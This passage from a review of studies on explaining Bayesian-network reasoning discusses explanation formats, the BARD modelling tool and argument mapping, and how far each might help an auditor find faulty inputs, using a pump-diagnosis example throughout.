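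The last row of the table is the most interesting for auditing. Users called the same network too simple more often when they saw explanations, apparently because the explanations showed how many possibilities the network left out. If that effect is real, explanations could prompt people to look for missing inputs. But the evidence is thin. Suermondt and Cooper call the difference significant at p = 0.10, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. They also analysed the 130 assessments as if they were independent, although each person made ten of them, so their p-values are probably too low.

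*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 124 members of the public, most of whom had little or no experience of Bayesian networks. One group saw a plain network with its probabilities, the closest condition in these experiments to a numerical summary. The other groups also saw written explanations, coloured and animated arrows, or both.

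One of their networks concerns an invented skin condition that might come from visiting a beach or from using a sunscreen. Learning that someone used the sunscreen makes a visit to the beach more likely, which greatly raises the probability of the condition. The sunscreen itself directly lowers that probability slightly. The explanations describe both effects, while the plain network shows only the arrows and the resulting probabilities.

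All three kinds of explanation improved scores on questions about how much a finding matters, by which route it matters, and how one finding changes the effect of another. Scores rose by between 0.21 and 0.51 of a mark per question, with one mark for a correct answer. For questions about how much a finding matters, the odds of a correct answer were 13.5 times as high with both text and colour as with the plain network.

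Readers could take the answers to these questions almost directly from the explanations. Nyberg and colleagues also asked questions that needed one further step, such as how the probability would change if the person had eaten an ice cream sold mainly at the beach. None of the explanations made a detectable difference to the answers to those questions. An auditor's questions nearly always need a further step, because no display shows that one of its own readings is wrong. Participants also couldn't open the probability tables, so they couldn't have checked the inputs.

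A test of understanding can also miss the assumptions people may make about what an explanation leaves unspecified. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) set out to measure these assumptions. For example, an engineer could correctly describe every arrow in the pump network and still assume that somebody had checked the maintenance records.

In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín showed 124 people a network's prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. They analysed 88 responses after excluding people who rushed or did poorly on a quiz. Most people said the explanation helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it. The researchers did not check whether the trust was deserved, and everyone saw the versions in the same order.

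The written comments are more useful. Some participants asked where the starting probabilities came from, or why "no damage" started as the most likely result of an accident. An auditor's register is meant to record the answers to these questions. People with no training asked them after about half an hour with a network, which is a good reason to let a pump's technician see the whole calculation.

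### Building the model yourself

Experiments have found the largest benefits when people build a model instead of reading one. BARD is a program that guides beginners step by step through building a Bayesian network, individually or in groups. Group members first work alone, then see each other's work under pseudonyms and revise their own.

Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested the version of BARD for individuals. The 29 people who used it scored 48 per cent on three difficult probability problems, while 30 people with a blank document and general advice scored 32 per cent. On the questions that the problems asked explicitly, the scores were 48 and 20 per cent. These differences are large (0.85 and 1.62 standard deviations), but the BARD users also had more training time, 3.5 hours compared with 1.5, and people joined a group according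 to the dates they signed up for rather than at random.

In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 BARD teams or to work alone with ordinary office software. The people working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods sufficient to solve every problem. The table gives average scores over the five weeks.

| Problem | BARD teams | Individuals | Maximum |
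|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 7.4 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 18 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 16 |

The second part of each two-part problem contains its main trap. In "kernel error", evidence for one cause should reduce belief in another, as when confirmed tuberculosis makes cancer less likely. The teams' lead grew from 4.3 points to 7.0 when this trap appeared. The trap in "cyberattack" is dependent evidence, the same kind of fault as the pump's repeated report. The lead didn't grow with this trap, and the teams earned only a third of the available points, partly because markers gave points for justifications that people often leave out. Even so, the result suggests that drawing a network doesn't ensure that people will handle double counting well.

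Korb and colleagues acknowledge that they compared teams with individuals, so some of the advantage may come from working together. About half of the participants in each condition dropped out before the end. The trial also can't show which parts of BARD helped. For example, BARD writes explanations of its networks in English, but Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) say in *BARD* that they hadn't tested whether these explanations improve people's analysis.

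For an auditor, the main limitation is that the problems supplied the correct probabilities. People who used BARD became better at combining good inputs, but the trials didn't test whether they would notice a bad one. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the user must still enter the right numbers.

Korb and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Fergus Bolger and colleagues that is closer to a search for missing inputs. Participants chose the variables and arrows for a network, looked at networks that supposedly came from teammates, and then revised their own. The revised networks were better by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. The researchers had selected the teammates' networks in advance, so real colleagues might help less. The experiment still supports a simple procedure for the pump, in which two engineers each draw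 a network before seeing the other's, then ask about every variable that appears in only one of them.

Argument mapping, in which people draw the structure of an argument as a tree, has a longer record in teaching. According to Korb and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Alvarez Ortiz found that a one-semester university course using it improved critical thinking scores by up to about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. That gain is worthwhile, but it came after months of practice in drawing arguments, so it doesn't show that an untrained engineer would find more faults in a graph somebody else had drawn.

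Intelligence analysts use a related method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, marks where the evidence is inconsistent with a hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. For the pump, high vibration and metal in the oil would both count against a sound bearing. The analyst has to list a full set of hypotheses at the start, which might lead someone to add a column for a rubbing impeller. But a repeated report would fill two rows and count twice, so an auditor who uses the matrix to look for missing possibilities should calculate the final probability separately, using a method that can allow for the overlap.

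### Why the results differ

A display seems to work best when it matches the check the reader has to make. An argument graph suits a logic puzzle because both show how claims follow from other claims. When the puzzle was a pattern of shapes, readers had to translate between the graph's boxes and the picture. Nyberg and colleagues similarly note that asking their questions in words gave written explanations an advantage over coloured arrows. In the pump's case, a graph suits checking whether the oil finding depends on the vibration alarm. For finding a mistyped reading, a copy of the sensor's log beside the entry would probably help more.

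Overload explains the apartment experiments well, because a short note about the unusual rooms removed the harm. It explains the graph results less well, because people in Wang and colleagues' trial found graphs more demanding than text for both kinds of problem, yet did better with graphs on one kind and worse on the other. Total effort seems to matter less than whether people direct it at the faulty part. Some readers of the verbal graphs complained about too many branches, so a large assurance case should probably first appear with most of its branches collapsed.

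Training affects how much people gain from a display. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, people's scores in the tutorial on the explanation tools predicted their later scores better than their scores in the basic tutorial on networks did. Motivation may matter too. In Wang and colleagues' verbal problems, graphs reduced acceptance of wrong answers mainly among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. But across both kinds of problem, the graphs made these people more inclined to reject correct answers as well. Professional auditors might benefit more than the online volunteers did, but neither experiment tested them. Training can't explain why graphs helped with one kind of problem and not the other, since every group had a tutorial.

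On the visual problems, people spent 28 seconds on a question with a graph and 37 on one with text, and they rated the graphs as more helpful. They also rejected correct answers 19 points more often with graphs. Wang and colleagues think the tidy diagrams made bad reasoning look credible. More likely, people found the reasons hard to check against the picture and guessed, because if the graphs had simply made the model more convincing, people should have accepted more of its correct answers too.

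Explanations can persuade people of wrong answers. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), people judged a program that translates questions into database queries, and they commonly said that its explanations were convincing even when it was wrong. Participants also complained about its confidence scores, and one was struck that it had given an incorrect answer a score of 99.99 per cent. A precise number can therefore also mislead people, and nobody has yet measured whether a diagram misleads them more than a number does.
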